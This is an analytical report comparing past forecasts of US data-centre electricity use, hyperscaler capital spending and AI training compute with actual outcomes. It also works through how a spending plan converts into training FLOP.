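By the mid-2000s there was better reason for concern, because electricity use by American data centres had nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Congress that these data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006. It projected that they would use about 125 TWh in 2011 if past trends continued, or 107 TWh if efficiency kept improving at its current pace.

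In 2011 Jonathan Koomey, a Stanford researcher, estimated actual use in 2010 at between 67 and 86 TWh. The EPA's trend projection implies about 108 TWh for that year, so r was between 0.62 and 0.79. Koomey's later *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* reports a 2016 Berkeley estimate of 70 TWh for 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. That implies about 67 TWh for 2010, the bottom of his earlier range, which makes r about 0.62 and the annual growth error about −11%.

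The EPA had also modelled more efficient scenarios, with use as low as 34 TWh in 2011, so the outcome was within its full range. According to ESJ's *Data Center Power Use Projections Miss the Mark*, Koomey attributed the shortfall mainly to fewer servers (the computers that fill a data centre) than forecast, rather than to greater efficiency in each machine. The number of ordinary servers in the United States doubled from 2000 to 2005 but grew by only about 20% in the next five years.

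The financial crisis of 2008 cut server orders, and virtualisation, software that lets one physical server do the work of several, reduced the number of servers companies needed. A company with ten servers that were each busy 10% of the time could move all the work onto two of them, each busy half the time, and switch off the other eight. Older servers drew almost as much power when idle as when busy, so this could save close to 80% of the electricity while doing the same work.

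After 2010, companies also moved work from their own server rooms to the hyperscalers' data centres, where servers were busier and cooling used less electricity. Annual growth in server shipments fell from 15% in the early 2000s to 3%, and nearly all of the remaining growth went to these large sites.

### The flat line that turned upward

The Berkeley researchers expected this to continue. In 2016 they projected 73 TWh for 2020, about 4% more than in 2014, and their other scenarios had electricity use falling. Eight years later Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, revised the history:

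| Year | 2016 report, TWh | 2024 report, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 | about 60 |
| 2018 | roughly flat | 76 |
| 2020 | 73 (projected) | above every 2016 scenario |
| 2023 | not covered | 176 |
| 2028 | not covered | 325–580 (projected) |

Koomey puts data centres at about 2% of US electricity in 2020, or roughly 80 TWh, so actual use was about 1.1 times the 2016 projection (r ≈ 1.1). The forecast was less accurate than that ratio implies, because its starting level was too high and its growth rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled out by 2020. Shehabi and colleagues had lowered the figure for 2014 by about 10 TWh after newer data showed fewer servers, more efficient cooling and large machines that used less power. From that lower starting point, electricity use rose by about a third in six years, instead of the projected 4%. Extending the nearly flat projection to 2023 would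 have given a figure too low by a factor of 2.4.

Shehabi and colleagues say that the 2016 scenarios missed the rise of AI. Servers with AI chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, not counting the electricity needed to cool them. But AI explains only part of the growth, because conventional servers' use also rose, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 over a similar period. AI explains even less of the growth in the first years of the upturn. Total use rose by about 16 TWh between 2016 and 2018. For AI to account for all of that, AI servers would have needed about 10 TWh in 2018, at least five times as much as in 2017. The easy savings from virtualisation and better cooling may also have been running out, so a forecaster who foresaw AI in 2016 could still have underestimated electricity use.

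The researchers project that US data centers will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. The range depends on how many AI chips manufacturers ship, how hard and how often owners run them, and how they cool them. The researchers already knew about these uncertainties. They also varied only known uncertainties in 2016, and the outcome fell outside every scenario, so the true range for 2028 is probably wider.

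Koomey, a leading critic of exaggerated forecasts, still warns against a "common tendency to overestimate" information technology's energy use. The record supports him up to about 2016, but the 2016 projection, which he co-wrote, was too low.

### How researchers estimate the electricity

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so even figures for past years come from models. *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022) reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications, traced their sources and sorted their methods into three groups.

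To make a bottom-up estimate, researchers multiply the number of machines of each type by their average power and the hours in a year, add the types together, and multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity to the electricity that reaches its computers. Ten million servers averaging 250 watts would use about 22 TWh a year, or 35 TWh at a PUE of 1.6. The Berkeley and EPA studies used this method. It is fairly reliable for the past, and for a few years ahead while orders for equipment are known.

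Top-down estimates start from measured totals, such as electricity bills or national statistics. They are accurate, but only one of the 46 publications relied on them. Ireland's statistics office has since published metered figures showing that data centres' electricity use rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. Use can therefore grow rapidly in one country even when the worldwide total is flat, which matters to that country's utilities.

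The third method, extrapolation, takes an estimate for one year and projects it forward, usually with growth in data traffic and an assumed gain in efficiency:

future electricity = present electricity × growth in traffic × (1 − yearly efficiency gain)^years

Small changes in the assumed efficiency gain have large effects. If traffic grows elevenfold in ten years and the electricity needed per unit of traffic falls by 5% a year, total electricity use grows 6.6-fold. If it falls by 20% a year, total use grows only 1.2-fold. A much-cited 2015 study by Andrae and Edler put the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2020 at 660 TWh in its expected case and 1,200 TWh in its worst case. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* lists estimates of 205 TWh for 2018 and 240 to 340 TWh for 2022. Even a higher estimate for 2021, from researchers whose work covers cryptocurrency mining,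 is only 350 to 500 TWh.

Mytton and Ashtine found that research groups often reused earlier groups' assumptions in their models. Andrae and Edler's model took its link between network traffic and electricity use from a 2013 paper, and The Shift Project, a French think tank, then used their model in a 2019 report that many newspapers quoted. Yet when the pandemic suddenly raised network traffic, telecoms companies' electricity use did not rise with it.

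One weakness of bottom-up studies is that they often share data. IDC's private figures appear in 43% of the publications, and some papers use them both directly and through other papers they cite. When several such studies agree, they may be repeating one firm's count of servers. Readers often can't check, since 11% of the sources had broken links and another 10% had citations too vague to follow.

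The estimates also diverge quickly for later years. Mytton and Ashtine found global estimates of 189 to 273 TWh for 2010 and 196 to 1,200 TWh for 2020. For 2030, IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use* reports projections from just over 200 to nearly 8,000 TWh, a factor of almost 40. The spread between forecasters need not match the spread of their errors, but it shows that different methods can give very different results at long horizons.

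### From revenue or electricity to computing

Mytton and Ashtine also report worldwide growth over roughly the decade before their review. Storage capacity grew 26-fold, network traffic 11-fold, and the number of server instances (separate workloads running on servers) about 7.5-fold. Electricity use rose by 6% between 2010 and 2018.

A forecaster in 2010 who assumed that each server instance would go on using the same amount of electricity would have predicted over 1,400 TWh for 2018, even with a perfect forecast of the number of instances. Actual use was 205 TWh. With the same assumption, a perfect forecast of electricity use would have led them to expect only 6% more server instances than in 2010, which was too low by a factor of seven. Server instances are only a rough measure of computing, since one can do far more work than another, so the error in FLOP could be larger or smaller.

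Cloud revenue is no better as a measure of computing. By IDC's figures, it grew almost eightfold between 2012 and 2020, but some of that growth came from changes in counting and some from work that companies had previously done on their own machines. Companies' internal data centres accounted for over 60% of the electricity that American servers used in 2014, but little more than 10% in 2023. When a company closes its server room and rents the same capacity, cloud revenue rises but the total amount of computing doesn't. Falling prices can make revenue understate the growth in computing, because customers get more for the same money.

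A forecaster cannot reliably convert one unit into another using their past ratio, because the ratio changes. From 2016 to 2020, worldwide cloud revenue grew about 2.4-fold while American data centres' electricity use grew by about a third. From 2020 to 2023, revenue roughly doubled again, to $669 billion, according to IDC's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Revenues Grew 19.9% Year Over Year in 2023* (2024), and the data centres' electricity use doubled too. A compute projection based on electricity therefore needs its own forecast of FLOP per kilowatt-hour. If that figure grows by 40% a year instead of an expected 20%, the projection will be only 46% of actual compute after five years, even if the electricity forecast is exactly right.

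## How have forecasts of AI spending and AI compute done so far?

Financial analysts underestimated the hyperscalers' capex in 2024, 2025 and 2026, by slightly more each year. Forecasts of AI training compute have a more mixed record, and the best-known early trend turned out to be far too steep.

### Three years of low forecasts

The consensus forecast is the average of analysts' published estimates of what each company will spend. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that spending would grow by about 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Spending grew by over 50% in both years. In December 2025, the consensus forecast for 2026 was $527 billion.

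The table compares these forecasts with spending figures from the fund manager Vanguard. Vanguard does not name the companies it counts, but its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to $1.1 trillion, which matches the total in S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capex of the five companies, $ billion | Growth | Consensus about a year before the end of the year, $ billion | r |
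|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | not given | |
| 2021 | 131 | 35% | not given | |
| 2022 | 159 | 21% | not given | |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | not given | |
| 2024 | 241 | 56% | 185 | 1.30 |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% | 289 | 1.44 |
| 2026 | 777 (partly estimated) | 87% | 527 | 1.47 |

The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are each the previous year's spending plus 20%. Vanguard's total for 2025 is lower than Epoch AI's figure of nearly $500 billion, probably because Epoch AI includes finance leases.

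Earlier forecasts for 2026 were even lower. In August 2025, analysts expected four of the companies to spend $402 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *A 400 billion bonanza* (2025). By October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had told investors to expect a combined $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That makes r about 1.8.

The companies underestimated their own spending too. In January 2026, the same four had forecast a little over $640 billion. In October 2024, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $83.9 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

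Extending the recent trend worked better. Epoch AI noted that if spending kept growing at 70% a year, as it had since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, which was faster growth than analysts or the companies then projected. In February 2026, after the companies had published their guidance, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) raised their estimate in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* to about $750 billion, or 67% growth. Growth of 87% exceeded both forecasts.

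But a forecaster who used a longer record would have done about as badly as the analysts. Projecting average annual growth since 2020 one year ahead gives an r of 1.34 for 2024, 1.37 for 2025 and 1.40 for 2026. The analysts' forecasts were close to this long-run average, and spending growth rose above it. Utility forecasters faced the same choice between a long and a short record in 1977.

Analysts have revised their forecasts for 2027 even more. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Dow Jones, 2026) reports an analysis of more than a decade of estimates by the magazine Barron's. By August 2026, consensus estimates for the 2027 fiscal year had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies since the first estimates, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, and the estimate for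 Microsoft, which changed least, rose by 78%.

The normal revision was upward even before the present surge, so analysts' first estimates tended to be low then too. Revisions to the 2027 estimates don't yet establish a forecast error, because 2027 has not happened.

### The pause of 2023

The five companies' spending fell by 3% in 2023, so that is the year to check for forecasts that were too high. In December 2022 the market research firm Dell'Oro expected spending on hyperscale data centres to grow in 2023, but much more slowly than the 28% it estimated for 2022, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscale data center capex to pause for ‘digestion’ in 2023* (2022). Dell'Oro later cut its growth forecast for 2023 to 5% (Dell'Oro Group's *2023 Hyperscale Capex Forecast Declines to 5 Percent Growth* (2023)).

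Growth of 5% would have taken the five companies' spending to $167 billion, so r is about 0.92. This small miss may come from a difference in definitions, since Dell'Oro counts only data centres. Extending the trend would have been badly wrong. Spending grew by 28% a year from 2020 to 2022, and continuing at that rate gives $204 billion for 2023, an r of 0.76. The caution that made analysts' forecasts too low in the next three years would have helped them in 2023.

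Dell'Oro also made one of the few long-range spending forecasts. In January 2022 it expected hyperscale data-centre spending to double in five years, and worldwide data-centre spending to reach $350 billion by 2026 (Vincent 2022, *Why hyperscale data center capex might tail off in 2023*). The five companies alone will spend more than twice that amount in 2026. Even if a quarter of their spending went on things other than data centres, r would be about 1.7 before counting anyone else's data centres.

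Anyone who scored the same forecast after two years would have concluded that it needed lowering. Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year, which would have raised the five companies' spending from $131 billion in 2021 to $173 billion in 2023 and $262 billion in 2026. On that rough test, r was 0.89 in 2023 and about 3.0 in 2026.

### What forecasters expect for 2027

In June 2026, the consensus forecast for 2027 capital spending was about $920 billion, which assumed that growth would drop from 84% to 22%. Goldman Sachs forecast $1.1 trillion, with a high case of $1.4 trillion (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). By September, the consensus had risen to $1.1 trillion and Goldman's forecast to $1.2 trillion (东方财富网, 2026, *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*). The consensus for 2026 and 2027 combined had risen by 66% since January, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion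 (赵, *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*).

The latest forecasts cover different lists of companies:

| Forecast for 2027 | Companies | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, September 2026 | 5 | 1,100 |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | 5 | 1,200 |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | 9, including four Chinese companies | over 1,500 |
| Consensus, November 2026 | 4 | 1,040 |
| Morgan Stanley, November 2026 | 8 | about 1,600 |

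The TrendForce figure comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the November consensus from 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), and the Morgan Stanley figure from Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026). Both consensus figures imply growth of a little over 40%, about twice what analysts expected at the start of 2024 and 2025, so analysts have partly adjusted their expectations.

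Some of the increase in spending will buy no extra compute. TrendForce, a market research firm, raised its forecast of spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. The main reasons were higher server prices, shortages that raised component prices, and suppliers who wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). A spending forecast can therefore be too low even when a chip forecast made at the same time is right.

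Hyperscaler capex is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. Goldman's economists point out that it leaves out private companies and most firms outside the United States, and that hyperscalers were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the AI boom. After adjusting for this, they estimate worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1.02 trillion, compared with the usual hyperscaler total of $794 billion, according to 卜 (2026), *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*.

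The companies say they will spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. But paying for this from their own earnings is getting harder. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs thought supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely than cash flow to limit spending. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. For the four companies in Fitzgerald's count, it had fallen by 70% in a year.

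The investment bank Jefferies reported in November that investors were demanding more to hold corporate debt and to insure it against default. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the AI spending race may peak, or at least pause, in 2026, according to 金融界. If he is right, the consensus spending forecast for 2027 will be the first in four years to be too high.

Analysts' consensus forecasts show almost no growth after 2027. Vanguard's figures are about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Anyone who bases a compute projection on these estimates is assuming that spending will level off within about a year. Analysts may believe this, or they may have put little work into years that few of their clients ask about.

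### Five projections of compute

Few AI developers publish how much compute they use, so the outcomes for compute are themselves estimates.

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is about 103 days, almost exactly the doubling time people had once claimed for Internet traffic. OpenAI presented this as a measurement of past growth, but many readers took it as a forecast. If that rate had continued until mid-2020, the largest model would have used roughly 100 million times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the actual figure for one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times.

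As with Internet traffic, the fast growth was real but ended about when people began to quote it. Epoch AI finds that compute at the frontier, meaning the ten largest models at any time, grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, much more slowly than before. It suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly at first. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. The early trend also depended on two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used unusually large amounts of compute to generate their own training data.

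Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines included a forecast of how much a developer would spend on one training run. The most expensive run in a published paper had then cost about $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Cotra expected the figure to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which was then the largest known run, cost about $490 million. That is about half of Cotra's figure, but growing a thousandfold in five years means doubling about every six months, so spending was only about six months behind her forecast.

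In 2022 CSET predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow, and might already have begun to, because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth rate.

CSET was right that the pace before 2018 could not last, but that slowdown had come four years before its report. The further slowdown it predicted did not happen. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year between February 2022 and May 2024, slightly above the rate for the whole period since 2010, although the uncertainty range is 1.5 to 11.8. GPT-4, released a year after the CSET report, used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. The report's first objection was cost. It assumed that budgets could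 not grow much further, but the five hyperscalers then increased their capex almost fivefold in four years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He projected that training compute would keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the largest cluster would have the equivalent of about a million H100 chips in 2026, ten million in 2028 and a hundred million in 2030. He expected total AI investment of around $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman's estimate for 2026 is $1.02 trillion, about twice his figure for that year and close to his figure for 2027.

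His forecast for a single cluster is harder to check. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI was using 1.2 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but these were spread over many sites.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, relies on a separate compute forecast that starts from chip production. That forecast put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year, to about 100 million at the end of 2027. This implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, which is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of the chips sold by then but above its estimate of the chips running. The comparison covers only the first nine months of a forecast that spans almost three years.

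| Projection | What it predicted | Outcome or latest estimate | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, 2018 | about 100-million-fold growth, 2012 to 2020 | 600,000-fold | 0.006 |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 | about $490 million | 0.5 |
| CSET, 2022 | slower growth, no figure | 4 to 5 times a year to 2024 | none |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | $1.02 trillion | 2.0 |
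| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | 1.1, or 0.7–0.9 |

These errors go in both directions, unlike the errors in capex forecasts. Forecasters who allowed for growth of roughly four or five times a year did best. Epoch AI tested that rate by projecting forward from GPT-3 (May 2020), which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At fourfold growth, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at fivefold growth 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵.

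That test makes the method look more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI chose the growth rate after seeing GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have found 3.2-fold growth a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projected to March 2023, these rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which differ by almost a factor of nine after less than three years. The actual figure was between the two, so a forecaster using either rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

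Forecasts of compute based on people's judgement have also been too high. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed predictions from a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found that forecasters had overestimated progress in compute but underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

### Who underestimated AI, and by how much?

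In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had taken part in a forecasting panel, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), he concludes that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

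| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
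| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Year AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |

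Annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, matters most for compute because revenue helps to pay for the next round of chips. The superforecasters' figure was already too low by at least 11% with five months still to go. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.7. Yet Todd reports that events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, so a forecast can evidently overestimate how fast AI abilities improve while underestimating revenue.

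There are exceptions. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the two companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections in October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic grew faster than expected, so a forecast of the industry's revenue could still come true, but a lender who relied on OpenAI's projection would have a problem. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have little effect on economic output and employment so far.

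Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents did better than Todd's summary suggests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The large errors were all underestimates, but good forecasts for one year ahead were possible.

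AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the old one. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, and he blames much of his error on this. The analysts who expected 20% growth in capex faced the same uncertainty and leaned more heavily towards the old rate.

### One boom, or several tests?

Three years of capex forecasts that were too low are much weaker evidence than three independent errors would be. The five companies compete for the same customers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and react to one another's plans. Each year, growth sped up when analysts expected it to settle down. This was a single shock that affected many forecasts, as the 2008 recession was for the twelve western utilities. AI revenue and benchmark scores don't add much independent evidence either, since better models bring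 in the revenue that pays for the chips.

Nearly all the capex forecasts also look only one or two years ahead. Companies have already signed leases and ordered equipment for that period, and cancelling would be expensive, but a forecast for 2030 depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

Forecasts can also look sound for years and then fail, as the railway traffic takers' revenue forecasts did in the 1840s and the United Nations forecast of electricity demand did after 1975.

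People who expect more underestimates can reasonably reply that analysts kept raising their forecasts for 2026. The consensus implied growth of about 27% in December 2025. By April 2026, analysts expected an increase from $379 billion to $622 billion, or 64%, on a somewhat narrower measure (S&P Global, 2026). By June they expected 84%. A forecaster who uses all the available information should revise upward about as often as downward, because any predictable revision could have been made sooner. Since each of these revisions was upward, analysts were probably adjusting too slowly to what they already knew.

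This is a reason to expect the next revision to be upward too, as long as spending is still speeding up, but it doesn't tell us when that will stop. In 1978, someone could have noticed that American utilities kept cutting their forecasts and assumed that demand would fall short of the latest one. They would have been right for several years but wrong from about 1983. If AI spending levels off, analysts who adjust slowly will keep forecasting growth after it has ended. Their forecasts will go from too low to too high just when accuracy matters most for compute projections.

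## How much running compute follows from a spending plan?

Analysts underestimated hyperscalers' spending three years in a row, but people who used their figures to forecast compute did not necessarily underestimate it by the same factor, because several steps separate a capex budget from a training run and a forecaster can go wrong at any of them.

### From dollars to a training run

The conversion is a product:

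training compute = capex × share spent on AI chips × performance per dollar × one developer's share × share used for the training run × utilisation × running time

The example below follows $100 billion through these steps. It treats an H100 as capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak.

| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share spent on AI chips and their servers | 60% | $60 billion |
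| Performance per dollar | one H100-equivalent per $21,000 | 2.9 million H100-equivalents |
| One developer's share | 12% | 340,000 H100-equivalents |
| Share used for the training run | 20% | 69,000 H100-equivalents |
| Utilisation | 30% | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Running time | 100 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The result is about nine times the training compute of GPT-4. It includes only the chips that this $100 billion buys, not the ones the developer has from earlier years.

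Only part of a spending plan goes on chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion (68%) goes on computer hardware. The share is lower for a hyperscaler's total capex, which also covers warehouses and ordinary servers. Owners who build their own power plants also have less left for chips. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the builder Crusoe says its data centres cost $19.2 billion a gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, while an ordinary empty building costs $9–11 billion a gigawatt.

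**Performance per dollar.** The $21,000 is based on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and is correct if hardware made up 68% of the site's cost. The figure depends heavily on the chip. Counting the whole site, one H100-equivalent cost about $31,000 at Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, and $48,000 at Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's. Future gains in performance per dollar are uncertain too. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 49% a year but also cites a historical rate of about 30%. After five years, the faster rate gives about twice as much compute for the same money.

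OpenAI disclosed having 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute. The amount of compute a company owns is a poor measure of how much it uses. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, but says roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

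These shares are changing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If both growth rates continued, two developers growing as fast as OpenAI would go from a combined 20% of the world's compute to 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. A projection that held their share constant would underestimate their compute at first. Once they had most of the world's compute, theirs could grow only slightly faster than the total. Shares can also change without any construction, as when Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre in 2026.

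**Share used for the training run.** This is probably the least certain factor, and the 20% in the table is only an assumption. Developers also use compute to serve users, run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu find that the run that produces the finished model takes a minority of R&D compute spending (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI). A developer that raised this share from 20% to 40% would double the compute for its largest run without buying more chips.

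Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses 30% in an example where 1,000 H100s perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. Frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Part of that growth came from running time, which can't keep growing 1.4-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall to about 3.4-fold a year.

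If each of the six factors after capex were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels, because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out.

### Spending can grow faster than compute

Suppose a company spends 60% more than last year, but the same hardware costs 20% more. It can buy 1.6/1.2 = 1.33 times as much hardware as last year. A forecaster who ignored the price rise would expect 1.6 times as much, which is too high by a fifth.

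TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, partly because of higher component prices. A price rise of just under 7% would use up all of the extra spending. Suppliers also want advance payments, so a company may pay in 2027 for parts that arrive in 2028.

TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to grow by only about 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Because newer servers are more powerful, the price per unit of compute would rise by less than that, or fall. If the average server did twice as much computing, shipped compute would grow 2.7-fold and its price per unit would fall by 29%. A projection of compute from spending therefore needs the price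 of a FLOP per second, which can't be calculated from server prices or shipments alone.

Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year, mainly because it sold more of them rather than because prices rose.

Developers that rent their compute pay by the hour, and Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A fixed budget therefore buys about 23% fewer hours, even though the number of chips in the world has not fallen.

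### Predicting investment from building plans

In the Federal Reserve staff study mentioned earlier, Brandsaas and colleagues started from individual building projects rather than company budgets. They used records of past projects from Dodge Construction Network, a firm that tracks American construction, to estimate how many projects developers abandon, how long the rest take to break ground, and how long construction then takes.

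They then applied the 33% abandonment rate and the 11-month wait to projects still in planning in September 2025, and added those already under construction. They spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period, so a $1 billion project built over 19 months added about $53 million a month. They summed the projects to get total investment and repeated the simulation 1,000 times to get a range.

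Averaged across the simulations, investment rose from an annual rate of $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of the simulations, the rate in that quarter was between about $240 billion and $450 billion. An abandonment rate of 45%, the top of the historical range, would lower average investment by about 18%.

By the end of 2027, most of the investment depends on plans that did not exist in September 2025. Investment would be about $360 billion a year if new plans arrived at a quarter of their 2024–25 pace, about $610 billion at the same pace, and about $930 billion at double the pace.

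The simulations closely followed the official figures into 2025. The forecast for mid-2026 is harder to check because the official statistics have no single category for data centre investment. The researchers estimated it by adding spending on data centre buildings to the amount by which computer purchases exceeded their earlier trend. Capex gives a rough check. The five largest hyperscalers are on course to spend $777 billion worldwide in 2026, so if more than about half of that goes into American data centres, the $370 billion forecast was probably too low.

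The method also relies on much smaller projects than today's. The sample included only 169 plans worth more than $250 million, with an average value of $700 million, and the estimate of building time for this group rests on 48 of them. The average new plan in 2025 was worth almost $2 billion. Even so, the study's formula for construction time holds up fairly well at far larger sites:

months to build = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

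It gives 27 months for both Abilene, which cost $31 billion, and New Carlisle, which has cost $39 billion so far. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to its last building, and New Carlisle took 32 months to reach its present size.

### Announced dates and actual megawatts

In November 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company statements to forecast when five American sites would pass one gigawatt of total power. Its later figures are for IT power, which leaves out cooling and other overheads. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, though closer to 1.5 times at Abilene.

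| Site and user | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | January 2026 | 910 MW, March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 946 MW, early November 2026 | 9 months at most |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW, late November 2026 | over 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW, end of November 2026 | about 11 months |
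| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW, November 2026 | about 4 months |

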